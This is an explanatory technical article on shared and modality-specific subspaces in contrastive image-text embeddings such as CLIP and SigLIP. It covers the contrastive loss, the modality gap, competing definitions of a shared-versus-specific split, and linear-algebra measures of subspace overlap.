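# Shared and modality-specific subspaces in image-text embeddings: definitions, measurements and evidence

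## What is a joint image-text embedding space?

A joint image-text embedding space is a vector space that represents both pictures and text. One neural network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of a few hundred numbers, called an embedding. A second network, the text encoder, turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture and a sentence describing it have embeddings that point in similar directions. A program can search a photo collection with a typed sentence, or label a picture, by comparing embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the best-known model of this kind, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet.

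A picture and its caption share only part of their content. The caption "a dog on a beach" leaves out the light and the camera angle, while its wording and language have no counterpart in the photograph. Researchers call each kind of input a modality, and they have asked whether some directions in the space represent what both modalities express and others represent what only one of them contains. The way training shapes the space gives reasons to suspect such a split.

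### From a picture and a caption to two vectors

In the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, the image encoder is a Vision Transformer. It cuts the picture into square patches, processes them as a sequence and produces a feature vector $f$ of 768 numbers. The text encoder, a Transformer of the kind used in language models, processes the caption as a sequence of word fragments and produces a feature vector $g$ of 512 numbers. The two networks share no weights, and at this stage their outputs have different lengths.

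Two matrices then bring the features to a common size. The image projection $W_I$ has 512 rows and 768 columns, the text projection $W_T$ has 512 of each, and so $W_I f$ and $W_T g$ both contain 512 numbers. Radford and colleagues compared this with a non-linear projection, noticed no difference in training efficiency and kept the linear one (which is convenient for anyone who later wants to study the space with linear algebra). Finally the model divides each vector by its own length:

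$$x = \frac{W_I f}{\lVert W_I f\rVert}, \qquad y = \frac{W_T g}{\lVert W_T g\rVert}.$$

Every embedding now has length 1, so all of them lie on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions. The dot product $x \cdot y$ equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCLIP*, write the whole comparison in one line,

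$$x \cdot y = \frac{f^\top (W_I^\top W_T)\, g}{\lVert W_I f\rVert\,\lVert W_T g\rVert},$$

and the formula makes it plain that, apart from the lengths in the denominator, the two projections affect the comparison only through their product.

### The contrastive loss

Training runs on batches of $N$ matched pairs; Radford and colleagues used 32,768 at a time. The model computes the cosine between every image and every text in the batch, which gives $N$ matches and $N^2 - N$ mismatches. For each image, a softmax converts its $N$ similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the right caption. The same calculation runs from each text to all the images, and the loss averages the two directions:

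$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right].$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. Dividing by a small $\tau$ magnifies the differences between similarities before the softmax. In CLIP, $\tau$ starts at 0.07 and is learned along with the model's other parameters. A cap keeps $1/\tau$ from exceeding 100, because larger values made training unstable. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the trained model has $\tau = 0.01$, which is at that cap.

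An example shows how much this matters. Suppose an image has cosine 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the only other caption in the batch. At a temperature of 0.01 the softmax compares $e^{30}$ with $e^{20}$, and the match gets the probability

$$\frac{e^{30}}{e^{30}+e^{20}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10}} \approx 0.99995.$$

The loss for this image is about 0.00005, so training has almost nothing left to correct, even though a cosine of 0.30 puts the picture and its caption more than 70 degrees apart. With the same two similarities, the probability of the match would be only 0.81 at the starting temperature of 0.07, and 0.52, barely above chance, at a temperature of 1.

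These values are realistic. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports a mean CLIP score (100 times the cosine) of 30.48 for matched pairs in COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs. For mismatches, *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.178 over 22,200 pairs, though these cover one narrow subject and use generated images. CLIP's training involved far more than one mismatch per image. If the match had a cosine of 0.30 and all 32,767 wrong captions in a full batch were at 0.20, the match would get a probability of only 0.40. If the wrong captions were at 0.10, that probability would again exceed 0.9999. A larger batch therefore requires a wider margin between matched and mismatched cosines, but it still doesn't require any particular absolute cosine.

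Adding the same amount to every similarity does not change the loss, so similarities of 0.90 and 0.80 give the same probabilities as 0.30 and 0.20. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025), in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss*, turned this into a precise condition. If the temperature is trainable, the image-to-text half of the loss can approach zero whenever each image has a similarity threshold, which may differ between images, that its own caption exceeds and all other captions stay below. The condition does not require an image and its caption to have the same vector, or even nearly the same.

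Every term in the formula also pairs an image with a text, so none compares two images or two texts. (Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, add such terms by putting mismatches from the same modality into the denominator.) Several researchers inferred from the missing terms that distances between images in CLIP must be partly arbitrary. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, respond that an image embedding can move without changing its similarity to one text, but its similarities to enough texts determine its position. Suppose $d$ linearly independent text embeddings in a space of $d$ dimensions form the rows of a matrix $Y$. The similarities of an image $x$ to those texts are $s = Yx$, so $x = Y^{-1}s$. The image-text similarities therefore determine every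 image embedding, and so every image-image similarity. The algebra is right, but it relies on texts that spread over all $d$ directions. In directions where the texts barely vary, a tiny error in $s$ becomes a large error in $x$.

### Four model families

Most of the evidence on a possible split comes from four families of models, the first of which is CLIP. OpenCLIP is an open-source project that trains models with CLIP's recipe on public data. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) describes versions trained on up to two billion image-text pairs from the LAION collection.

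SigLIP has a different loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, dropped the softmax and made every image-text combination a yes-or-no question of its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)}},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Training adjusts both the scale $t$, which plays the part of $1/\tau$, and the bias $b$. They start at 10 and −10, so that at first nearly every pair counts as a mismatch, as nearly every pair is. Here a single threshold, $-b/t$, has to separate matches from mismatches for the whole data set, which is stricter than CLIP's threshold per image. But since $b$ is itself adjustable, the absolute level of the similarities is free once more.

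*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss and adds others. One trains the image encoder together with a network that writes captions and locates objects. In the last fifth of training, further losses use only images. They train the encoder to reproduce, from a partial or masked view of an image, the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the full image. SigLIP 2 is therefore the exception to the rule that training uses only image-text comparisons. The added losses seem to change the overall distribution of similarities very little. Herzog and Wang plotted histograms of image-image and image-text cosines for SigLIP and SigLIP 2 and found that the two models' histograms were almost identical.

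### Measuring performance

Researchers often use two tests to find out what a change to an embedding space broke. One is zero-shot classification, in which the model labels images without training on the labels. A program inserts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}", embeds the sentences, and gives each image the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. The best CLIP model of 2021 correctly classified 76.2 per cent of ImageNet's images this way, choosing from 1,000 classes.

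Retrieval directly tests how well a model matches images and captions. Given a caption, the model ranks all the images in a pool, and recall at $k$ is the share of captions whose own image appears among the top $k$. The test also runs from images to captions. On the COCO test set of 5,000 images, Radford and colleagues report that CLIP's recall at 1, 5 and 10 is 58.4, 81.5 and 88.1 per cent for finding captions, and 37.8, 62.4 and 72.2 per cent for finding images. Some papers add the six figures into one score, RSUM, which has a maximum of 600. CLIP's RSUM is 400.4.

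Recall depends heavily on pool size, so figures from different papers often cannot be compared. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, measured 74 per cent recall at 1 on COCO for CLIP ViT-L/14, with pools of 256. Tschannen and colleagues list 56.3 per cent in one direction and 36.5 per cent in the other for the same model on the standard test.

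Both tests depend only on which candidate scores highest, so their results, like the loss, are unaffected by how close a picture and its caption are in absolute terms.

### A little linear algebra

A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding a few chosen vectors, such as a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. Orthogonal projection maps a vector to the nearest point in a subspace. If the columns of a matrix $B$ are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, the projection of $x$ is $BB^\top x$, and the remainder $x - BB^\top x$ is perpendicular to the subspace.

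The covariance of a set of embeddings is a matrix $C$ that records how each pair of coordinates varies together. For any unit vector $u$, the variance of the embeddings along $u$ is $u^\top C u$, so $C$ can be used to find the directions in which the embeddings vary most and those in which they are nearly constant. Applying any matrix amounts to a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation (ignoring reflections). The singular values are the stretch factors, and a value near zero means that the matrix shrinks vectors in the corresponding direction almost to zero.

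Single coordinates carry little meaning in these spaces. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) point out that applying the same rotation to all image and text embeddings leaves every dot product, and hence the loss, unchanged. Since the loss doesn't favor individual coordinates over mixtures of them, a claim that images and text share part of the space has to be about subspaces and angles.

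### The modality gap

In 2022, Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in separate regions, with no mixing. They called this the modality gap and also found it in models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences. They measured it as the difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding for 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO. This gap vector had a length of 0.82, in a space where no two points lie more than 2 apart. Some later papers, such as *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), report the squared length, which would be 0.67 here. The cause is still disputed, and candidates include the random starting weights, the loss and the training data.

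The gap persisted as models improved. In the table, the accuracy and recall figures come from Tschannen and colleagues and are for ViT-B/16 models. The gap lengths come from Dhimoïla and colleagues, who used ViT-B/16 for the two SigLIP models but ViT-B/32 for CLIP and OpenCLIP.

| Model | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy (%) | COCO recall at 1, text to image (%) | COCO recall at 1, image to text (%) | Length of gap vector on COCO |
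|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.3 | 33.1 | 52.4 | 0.82 |
| OpenCLIP | 70.2 | 42.3 | 59.4 | 0.72 |
| SigLIP | 76.2 | 47.2 | 64.5 | 1.04 |
| SigLIP 2 | 78.2 | 52.1 | 68.9 | 1.05 |

The two models with the widest gaps are also the best at matching. A wide gap is therefore clearly compatible with good retrieval, but this is no evidence that a gap helps, because the two models also differ from the others in data and training. The separation can also be complete. Bangachev and colleagues tested eight SigLIP models on ImageNet, and in each one a single linear rule separated image embeddings from text embeddings without error.

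A simple construction, which the same authors take over from earlier work on the sigmoid loss, shows how a space can match pairs well and still keep the modalities apart. Give each pair a common vector $w_i$ of length 1, and set

$$x_i = \left(\delta w_i,\ \sqrt{1-\delta^2}\right), \qquad y_i = \left(\delta w_i,\ -\sqrt{1-\delta^2}\right).$$

The last coordinate encodes only the modality. The similarity of image $i$ to text $j$ is $\delta^2\, w_i \cdot w_j - (1-\delta^2)$. The term $1-\delta^2$ lowers the similarity of every image-text pair equally, so it cancels in CLIP's loss. With $\delta^2 = 0.65$, each matching pair has a cosine of 0.30, as in the example above. This space splits exactly into one direction for the modality and all directions orthogonal to it for the content that images and captions share.

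In the construction, the gap vector accounts for the entire distance between a picture and its caption, but in CLIP it accounts for only about half of the mean squared distance. A mean cosine of 0.305 on COCO implies a mean squared distance of $2(1-0.305) = 1.39$ between matched embeddings, and a gap vector of length 0.82 contributes 0.67 of that. (The two figures come from different studies, so the share is approximate.) The other half varies from pair to pair and may hold what only the picture or only the caption contains. Such content could survive training if, for example, caption embeddings had no component along some directions. Whatever the image embeddings stored there would then drop out of every image-text dot product, and Herzog and Wang's recovery of images from text similarities would fail in those directions. But the varying half could also be common content that the two encoders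 place along different directions, or error. These possibilities can't be distinguished from the gap vector alone, because it is only a difference between two averages.

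## What does it mean to split the space into shared and modality-specific parts?

Part of the distance between a picture and its caption may come from content that only one of them has. To test this, one first has to say what it would mean for a space to keep such content apart. Zhao (2024), in *Approximate Fiber Product*, gave the most explicit answer: the joint space $Z$ is a sum of three orthogonal subspaces,

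$$Z = Z_s \oplus Z_I \oplus Z_T.$$

$Z_s$ holds the meaning that images and text share, $Z_I$ holds visual content with no counterpart in text, and $Z_T$ holds linguistic content with no counterpart in images. The symbol $\oplus$ denotes a direct sum, so every vector in $Z$ can be written in exactly one way as a sum of one vector from each subspace.

Three orthogonal projections, $\Pi_s$, $\Pi_I$ and $\Pi_T$, extract the parts. They add up to the identity, so nothing gets lost, and applying any one of them after another gives zero ($\Pi_s\Pi_I = 0$, for example), so no part contains a piece of another. An image embedding $x$ has no component in $Z_T$, and a text embedding $y$ has none in $Z_I$:

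$$x = x_s + x_I, \qquad y = y_s + y_T.$$

The squared lengths of the parts add up to the squared length of the whole, $\lVert z\rVert^2 = \lVert \Pi_s z\rVert^2 + \lVert \Pi_I z\rVert^2 + \lVert \Pi_T z\rVert^2$. CLIP's embeddings have length 1, so in a space like CLIP's the squared lengths of the parts can be read as fractions of the whole. A picture's embedding could be, for instance, 40 per cent shared and 60 per cent image-specific.

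Zhao posited this structure and derived consequences from it, but did not test it on CLIP or any other model.

### Problems with the strict definition

Zhao defines "orthogonality" as the condition that any two of the subspaces meet only at zero, which is too weak to make them orthogonal. The lines along $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ meet only at zero, but the angle between them is 45 degrees, so the squared lengths of a vector's parts along these lines don't generally add up to the vector's squared length. For example, $(2,1)$ is the sum of $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, whose squared lengths are 1 and 2, but its own squared length is 5. The difference of 2 is twice the dot product of the parts.

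With three subspaces, the condition doesn't even guarantee a direct sum. Any two of the lines along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ meet only at zero, but $(1,1)$ lies on the third line and is also the sum of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Zhao lists unique decomposition as a separate condition, which excludes these three lines but still allows the two lines at 45 degrees. Only the equations for the projections require right angles, so they are the better statement of the hypothesis.

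Subspaces that intersect only at zero can still share information, even if they are orthogonal, so zero intersection doesn't ensure the separation it is supposed to. Suppose every embedding has the form $(a, a)$. The two axes are perpendicular, but the first coordinate completely determines the second. Shared information depends on how the coordinates vary together across embeddings, which the angle between the axes doesn't determine.

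A more basic problem is that every space satisfies the algebra. Set $Z_s = Z$ and let $Z_I$ and $Z_T$ contain only the zero vector, and all the conditions hold for any model whatever. The hypothesis has content only together with a rule for deciding what is common to images and text. Zhao comes closest to such a rule in describing $Z_s$ as the span of the shared components of all images and all texts together. But if the image components vary only along one axis and the text components only along another, both axes belong to that span, although the two modalities have no direction in common. (The same example contradicts Zhao's claim that $Z_s$ can't have more dimensions than the image embeddings or the text embeddings have. Here it has two, and they have one each.)

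Proposition 5 in Zhao's paper seems to fail as well. It states that if $Z_s$ has far fewer dimensions than $Z$, then for any $\epsilon > 0$

$$\sup_{x,\,y}\ \lVert x_s - y_s\rVert^2 \ge \epsilon,$$

and concludes that strict alignment is infeasible. The proof merely asserts that a small subspace has no room for enough shared features. Since CLIP's embeddings have length 1 and projection never lengthens a vector, two shared parts can't be more than 2 apart, so their squared distance can't exceed 4. For $\epsilon = 5$ the proposition is false. A weaker version with small $\epsilon$ would tell us little, because the supremum runs over mismatched pairs too, and a good model places those far apart. Even a one-dimensional $Z_s$ allows every picture to have exactly the same shared part as its own caption. What a small $Z_s$ does limit is the number of different captions that the model can keep apart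 by a given margin.

The loss that Zhao suggests for training a model with this structure contains a similar mistake. One term is meant to keep the modality-specific parts from vanishing, but it adds their squared lengths to a quantity that training minimizes, so it would shrink them toward zero.

### Why right angles matter

None of this makes the strict version useless. It has a consequence that looser versions lack, and one can see it by multiplying out the dot product of an image and a text:

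$$x\cdot y = x_s\cdot y_s + x_s\cdot y_T + x_I\cdot y_s + x_I\cdot y_T.$$

If the three subspaces are orthogonal, the last three terms are zero and $x\cdot y = x_s\cdot y_s$, so only the shared parts affect how well a picture matches a caption. If they are not orthogonal, the other terms can be nonzero. Suppose $Z_T$ encodes the language of a caption and is at 45 degrees to a direction in $Z_s$ that represents beaches. Then some pictures of beaches would be more similar to French captions than to English ones with the same meaning. Each pair of subspaces must be orthogonal. If $Z_I$ and $Z_T$ are both orthogonal to $Z_s$ but not to each other, the term $x_I \cdot y_T$ can still be nonzero.

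CLIP's contrastive loss depends on the embeddings only through these dot products. In an orthogonal split, the specific parts can therefore influence the loss in just one way, through the fixed length of the embedding: the longer $x_I$ is, the shorter $x_s$ has to be. With $\theta$ for the angle between the shared parts,

$$x\cdot y = \lVert x_s\rVert\,\lVert y_s\rVert\cos\theta.$$

A COCO photograph and its caption typically have a cosine of 0.30, but very different values on the right-hand side can produce that same cosine. The shared parts might point in exactly the same direction and make up 30 per cent of each embedding's squared length, with the other 70 per cent specific to one modality. Or the embeddings might have no modality-specific parts, and their shared parts might be 73 degrees apart.

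The modality gap doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. In the earlier construction, one axis encodes only the modality. That axis can't lie in $Z_I$, because texts have a component along it, and it can't lie in $Z_T$, because images do. If it lies in $Z_s$, the "shared" subspace contains a direction that carries no shared meaning. One could add a fourth subspace for the axis, or subtract each modality's mean first, which sets the coordinate to zero for every embedding and leaves nothing to assign. Whether a space like this has a modality-specific part can therefore depend on whether the analyst has centered the embeddings, and a claim about the split is incomplete unless it says so either way.

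### Looser definitions

Dhimoïla and colleagues start from features instead of subspaces. They use a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary direction is a feature, and the number that multiplies it is its activation. A feature's energy $E$ is its mean squared activation, and its modality score compares its energy on images with its energy on text:

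$$\mu = \frac{E^{\text{img}}}{E^{\text{img}} + E^{\text{txt}}}.$$

Features with scores between 0.05 and 0.95 count as bimodal, and the others as unimodal. The shared part $\Gamma$ consists of all sums of bimodal features with non-negative weights. The image-specific part $\Omega_I$ and the text-specific part $\Omega_T$ are defined in the same way, using image-only and text-only features respectively.

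These cutoffs are generous, since a feature with 19 times as much energy on images as on text still counts as bimodal. The method rests on a much stricter assumption, which Dhimoïla and colleagues call Iso-Energy, that a truly shared concept has the same energy in both modalities. As a criterion for shared meaning, Iso-Energy can produce both false positives and false negatives. A feature could have equal energy in both modalities but respond to dogs in pictures and to French in captions. A feature for the sky could mean the same thing in both modalities but have much more energy on images, because photographs show the sky far more often than captions mention it.

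The paper therefore distinguishes when a feature activates ("unimodal" or "bimodal") from what information it carries ("modality-specific" or "cross-modal"). For example, the presence of cropping artifacts in a picture is modality-specific information. Dhimoïla and colleagues trained an autoencoder with an extra alignment penalty to test whether the two classifications coincide in a real model.

A set of non-negative sums is a cone, and separate cones need not lie in separate subspaces. In the plane, the wedge from 0 to 45 degrees and the wedge from 90 to 135 degrees meet only at zero, but each spans the whole plane, so no linear projection can keep one and delete the other. This problem can arise in practice when the dictionary is large. The main experiments use 4,096 features for the 512-dimensional CLIP model. Any 512 linearly independent bimodal features would span the space and leave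 no room for an orthogonal modality-specific part.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, drop the requirement that a shared concept have a single direction. In their model, a picture and its caption have the same list of non-negative concept strengths $z_1, \dots, z_n$, most of them zero, but each modality has its own directions for the concepts:

$$x = \Phi z = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \Psi z = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i.$$

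The unit vector $\phi_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ in image embeddings, and $\psi_i$ is its direction in text embeddings. If only concept $i$ is present, the similarity is $z_i^2\,\phi_i\cdot\psi_i$. A concept contributes half as much when its two directions are 60 degrees apart as when they are identical, and nothing when they are at right angles.

In the extreme case, images encode "dog" along $(1,0)$ and captions encode it along $(0,1)$, so a picture has the embedding $(z, 0)$ and its caption has $(0, z)$. The information is fully shared, because $z$ can be recovered exactly from either embedding, but the directions are not. A sparse autoencoder might well learn one image-only feature and one text-only feature for this concept. Both features are unimodal if classified by which inputs activate them, though both carry cross-modal information. Under Zhao's algebra, the two axes can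 be $Z_I$ and $Z_T$, or they can both belong to $Z_s$.

Lee and colleagues also prove that if the mean cosine of matched pairs is below 1, at least one concept must have different directions in the two modalities. If all the directions agreed, then $\Phi = \Psi$, so $x = y$ and every cosine would be 1. CLIP's matched pairs have cosines far below 1, so under this model the conclusion holds for CLIP. But the conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a picture and its caption have the same $z$, which leaves only the directions to differ. The proofs about autoencoders also allow some of the vectors $\phi_i$ or $\psi_i$ to be zero, to represent content that one modality never expresses. The "different direction" that the theorem guarantees could therefore be a concept whose vector is zero in one modality.

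One can also define the parts without geometry, so images and text don't need a common space. *An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the number of bits that knowing $A$ saves, on average, in describing $B$. Let $X$ be an image, $Y$ its caption, and $S$ a representation computed from the image. $S$ is a good shared representation if it keeps nearly all of $I(X;Y)$ and reveals as little as possible about the image beyond what the caption reveals. A good image-specific representation captures as much as possible of what the caption leaves out and has little mutual information with $S$.

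The ideal is a representation with all the common bits and no others:

$$I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) = I(S;X).$$

Choi and Kwak (2026), in *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations*, describe a setting where the ideal split is possible. Each input consists of a shared factor and a unique factor, all independent of one another, and the mutual information between the two inputs equals the information content of the shared factor. Wang and colleagues stress that real data often don't allow such a clean split. Suppose dogs come in two equally common sizes, and caption writers name the size correctly 80 per cent of the time. The caption then provides 0.28 bits about the size. To keep all 0.28 bits, a representation of the picture has to record which size the dog is. That takes a full bit, including 0.72 bits that the caption doesn't provide. A representation that records less loses some of the shared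 information. So no representation of the picture can separate the shared content from the image-only content in this case.

Information about a target has a fourth component, which the three-way split lacks. *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) divides what two inputs reveal about a target into redundancy, which both provide, two unique parts, and synergy, which is available only from the inputs together. CLIP's training task is an example of synergy. Suppose the target is whether a caption belongs to a picture, with half the pairs matched and half shuffled. Neither the picture nor the caption alone reveals anything about the answer, so all the information is synergy. Yet one gets the answer by comparing the content they have in common. Being shared by two inputs is therefore different from being redundant for a particular target.

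Some models have a split because their designers trained it in. *Inconsistent Matters* (2023), which presents a system for detecting rumors from images and text, uses a matrix $W$ to extract shared features and matrices $P_I$ and $P_T$ to extract specific ones. An added loss pushes $W P_I^\top$ and $W P_T^\top$ toward zero. At zero, the rows of $W$ are perpendicular to the rows of the other two matrices, a stronger condition than zero intersection. The loss does not force $P_I$ and $P_T$ apart, and the system subtracts the image-specific features from the text-specific ones to measure how much the two disagree. *Multimodal Semantic Communication using Shared and Unique Representation Decomposition* (2026) instead separates the features statistically, by training the model so that the estimated mutual information between shared and unique features is close to zero. CLIP's loss has neither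 kind of term, so any split in CLIP is a by-product of its training.

### Rankings and the limits of orthogonality

If specific parts contribute nothing to image-text similarity, deleting them should not change which caption a model ranks first. Dhimoïla and colleagues state this as their Proposition 1. They write a query as $v = \gamma + \omega$, with the content $\gamma$ in $\Gamma$ and the modality-specific component $\omega$ in an orthogonal subspace $\Omega$, and conclude that if visual and textual information are orthogonal, removing $\omega$ preserves the ranking. For two candidates $y_1$ and $y_2$ of length 1, the difference between their scores is

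$$\cos(v, y_1) - \cos(v, y_2) = \frac{\gamma\cdot(y_1 - y_2) + \omega\cdot(y_1 - y_2)}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If $\omega\cdot y$ is the same for every candidate, the second term in the numerator vanishes and the order depends only on the content. This condition holds when $\omega$ is image-specific and the candidates are texts with no image-specific component, because every $\omega\cdot y$ is then zero. It also holds for the modality axis in the construction above, where all texts have the same coordinate. If $\omega\cdot y$ varies between candidates by at most $\varepsilon$, any two candidates whose content terms differ by more than $\varepsilon$ stay in the order given by those terms.

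It is not enough for $\Gamma$ and $\Omega$ to be orthogonal. Dhimoïla and colleagues illustrate this in the plane, with modality on the first axis and content on the second. The query is $(1, 0.5)$, and the candidates are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. The full query has cosines of 0.95 and −0.32 with them, while its content alone ties them. They propose changing the query's content to turn the tie into a reversal, but this can't work because the candidates have the same content coordinate. Changing the candidates to $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ does produce a reversal, since the full query strongly favors the first and the content alone favors the second. However, these candidates have components along the query's modality axis, which strict orthogonality between image-specific and text-specific directions would rule out.

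Even with all three right angles in place, the guarantee has a limit. The proof edits only the query and leaves the candidates at length 1. Someone who removes the specific parts from both sides and then compares cosines also rescales each candidate, and that can change the order. Let the first two of four axes be shared, the third image-specific and the fourth text-specific, and take one image and two captions:

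$$x = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8,\ 0), \quad y_1 = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.8), \quad y_2 = (0.7,\ 0.7,\ 0,\ 0.141).$$

All three vectors have length 1, up to rounding. The dot products are $x\cdot y_1 = 0.36$ and $x\cdot y_2 = 0.42$, so $y_2$ ranks higher. Deleting the third and fourth coordinates doesn't change either dot product. But it leaves $(0.6, 0)$ for the image, $(0.6, 0)$ for $y_1$ and $(0.7, 0.7)$ for $y_2$, and rescaling these to length 1 gives cosines of 1 for $y_1$ and 0.71 for $y_2$, so $y_1$ now ranks higher.

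Rescaling divides each candidate's score by the length of its shared part. Here $y_2$ initially scored 1.17 times as high as $y_1$, but its shared part is 1.65 times as long, so $y_1$ scores higher after the division. If all candidates had shared parts of the same length, the ranking would not change. The shared part of $y_1$ points in exactly the same direction as the image's, and $y_1$ initially scored lower only because most of its squared length was text-specific. Rescaling corrects an error if that long text-specific part only reflects style, but it discards useful evidence if a short shared part indicates a vague caption.

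Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured the effect of rescaling in CLIP and SigLIP. They deleted the direction along which the pooled image and text embeddings vary most, which is nearly the same as the direction of the gap vector. Across 16 retrieval set-ups on COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, deletion alone lowered the mean of recall at 1, 5 and 10 by 0.071. Deletion followed by rescaling lowered it by 0.143, from 0.851 to 0.707. When they replaced rescaling with weighting each candidate by a power of its remaining length, using an exponent computed from the geometry, mean recall was 0.844.

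Rescaling thus doubled the loss, but deleting the direction without rescaling still caused a loss of 0.071. If the direction had belonged to only one modality, as in Zhao's scheme, it would have contributed nothing to any image-text dot product, and deleting it would have caused no loss. The same would be true if it had only added a constant offset to the dot products. In these models, both images and texts have components along that direction, and the product of the two varies enough between candidates to affect the ranking.

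## How can such a split be measured?

Zhao's definition names three subspaces, but a trained model supplies only two sets of points: the embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of $n$ pictures and the embeddings $y_1,\dots,y_n$ of their captions. Most measurements start from the two means, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, and three covariance matrices:

$$C_I=\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^\top,\qquad C_T=\frac1n\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)(y_i-\bar y)^\top,$$

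$$C_{IT}=\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)^\top.$$

$C_I$ and $C_T$ describe how each modality varies by itself. Only the cross-covariance $C_{IT}$ depends on which caption is paired with which image, so shuffling the captions leaves $C_I$ and $C_T$ unchanged. A measure that uses only those two matrices can therefore show that images and text vary along the same directions, but not that they express the same content there.

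### Comparing directions of variation

The simplest test takes the $k$ directions along which text varies most and asks how much of the images' variance lies along them. If the columns of $U_T$ are the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $C_T$, the captured share is

$$R_{T\to I}(k)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(U_T^\top C_I\,U_T)}{\operatorname{tr}(C_I)}.$$

A share of 1 means that images don't vary outside the leading text directions. A measured share means little unless it is compared with both the average share for a random $k$-dimensional subspace and the largest share that any $k$ directions can capture. The average is $k/d$ for any $C_I$, because the projection matrix of a random subspace averages $(k/d)$ times the identity. The largest is the share captured by the images' own $k$ leading directions.

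The test has to run in both directions. Suppose images vary equally along 100 axes and text varies along only 10 of them. The 10 text directions capture 10 per cent of the image variance, but the 100 image directions capture all of the text variance. Both numbers are needed to show that this space has, in Zhao's terms, an image-specific part and no text-specific part.

A single strong direction can also produce a high share. If 60 per cent of the image variance lies along one axis and text also varies along it, the share is at least 0.6, even if images and text have no other direction in common. Variance is also a poor guide to usefulness. *DEFTS* (2026) projects image embeddings onto the span of the text embeddings of class names, and compares this with a random subspace and with the leading image directions, all of equal rank. The text subspace consistently works better for classifying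 images than the leading image directions, although those capture the most image variance by construction. On several datasets it also works better than the full embeddings.

Principal angles leave variance out and compare only the subspaces. One finds the unit vector in the first subspace and the unit vector in the second that are closest together, records the angle, and repeats the search among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases of two $k$-dimensional subspaces, the singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of all $k$ angles. The overlap is the mean of their squares:

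$$\operatorname{ov}(U,V)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_j=\frac1k\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, apply this measure to CLIP. They prefer it to counting the dimensions that two subspaces have exactly in common, because in noisy data of high dimension that count is almost always zero.

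Take the plane spanned by $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the plane spanned by $e_1$ and $\cos 60^\circ e_2+\sin 60^\circ e_3$, where $e_1, e_2, e_3$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Then

$$U^\top V=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

so the cosines are 1 and 0.5, the angles are 0 and 60 degrees, and the overlap is $(1+0.25)/2=0.625$. These planes have exactly one line in common. Two planes with both angles at about 38 degrees also have an overlap of 0.625, and they have no line in common. It is better to report the whole list of angles than their average.

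### How much overlap does chance produce?

Two independent random subspaces of dimension $k$ have an expected overlap of $k/d$, by the same averaging argument as before. For 50 directions in 512 dimensions this is about 0.10. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use the undivided sum of squared cosines to compare components of language models, and they also derive its variance for random subspaces:

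$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_j\cos^2\theta_j\Big)=\frac{2k^2(d-k)^2}{d^2(d-1)(d+2)}.$$

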